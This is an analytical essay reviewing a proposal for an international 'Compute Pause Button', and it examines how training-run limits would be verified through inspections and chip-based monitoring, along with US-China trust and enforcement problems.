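*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above an agreed size. Governments would agree on limits, enforce them through licences or caps built into chips, and then audit the records. The paper compares these three tasks to taxation, where legislators decide what people owe, employers deduct it from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. If one of the three is missing, the others achieve little,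 because an agreement without audits invites secret violations and auditors need a clear rule to check against.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that credible mechanisms for such a pause already exist. This is true of inspections and export controls, but the claim seems premature for caps built into chips, judging by Ansari's ratings. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are also the least developed. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves say that some of the hardware isn't ready and that they don't assume the political will exists.

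Without special chips, an agreement would depend heavily on frequent inspections. At 30% of peak speed, a site with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. An inspector who came every three months might arrive long after a forbidden run had finished and would have to find traces of it in the records. Visiting the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW every two weeks would take roughly 9,000 to 34,000 visits a year, while the International Atomic Energy Agency makes about 3,000 a year to nuclear sites. An agreement would therefore need either many more inspectors than nuclear control has or monitoring equipment that stays in the data centres.

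Each side would also have to trust that equipment. Chinese officials who suspect Nvidia's ordinary chips of having back doors are unlikely to welcome an American meter in their most important data centres, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. Publishing the design would let both sides look for flaws, but it would not prove that an installed device matches the design, so they would also need to take apart a random sample of devices.

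The recent history of export controls makes trust harder to build. The United States has presented its chip controls as a matter of national security, but it has also suspended one control during a trade truce and allowed H200 sales for a fee. China could reasonably wonder whether a safety agreement was another way to hold back its industry. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and other American supporters of strict controls think the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too, and they see chip controls as the way to ensure that.

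If the United States or China broke the agreement, no court or police force could make it stop. A small country that broke the agreement might lose its supply of chips, but the United States and its allies make most of the world's AI chips, and China can make some of its own. The main penalty for either would be that the other stopped complying too. The prospect of this deters cheating only if both governments prefer the agreement to an open race and inspectors discover a forbidden training run before the cheater gains a lead that makes the penalty irrelevant.
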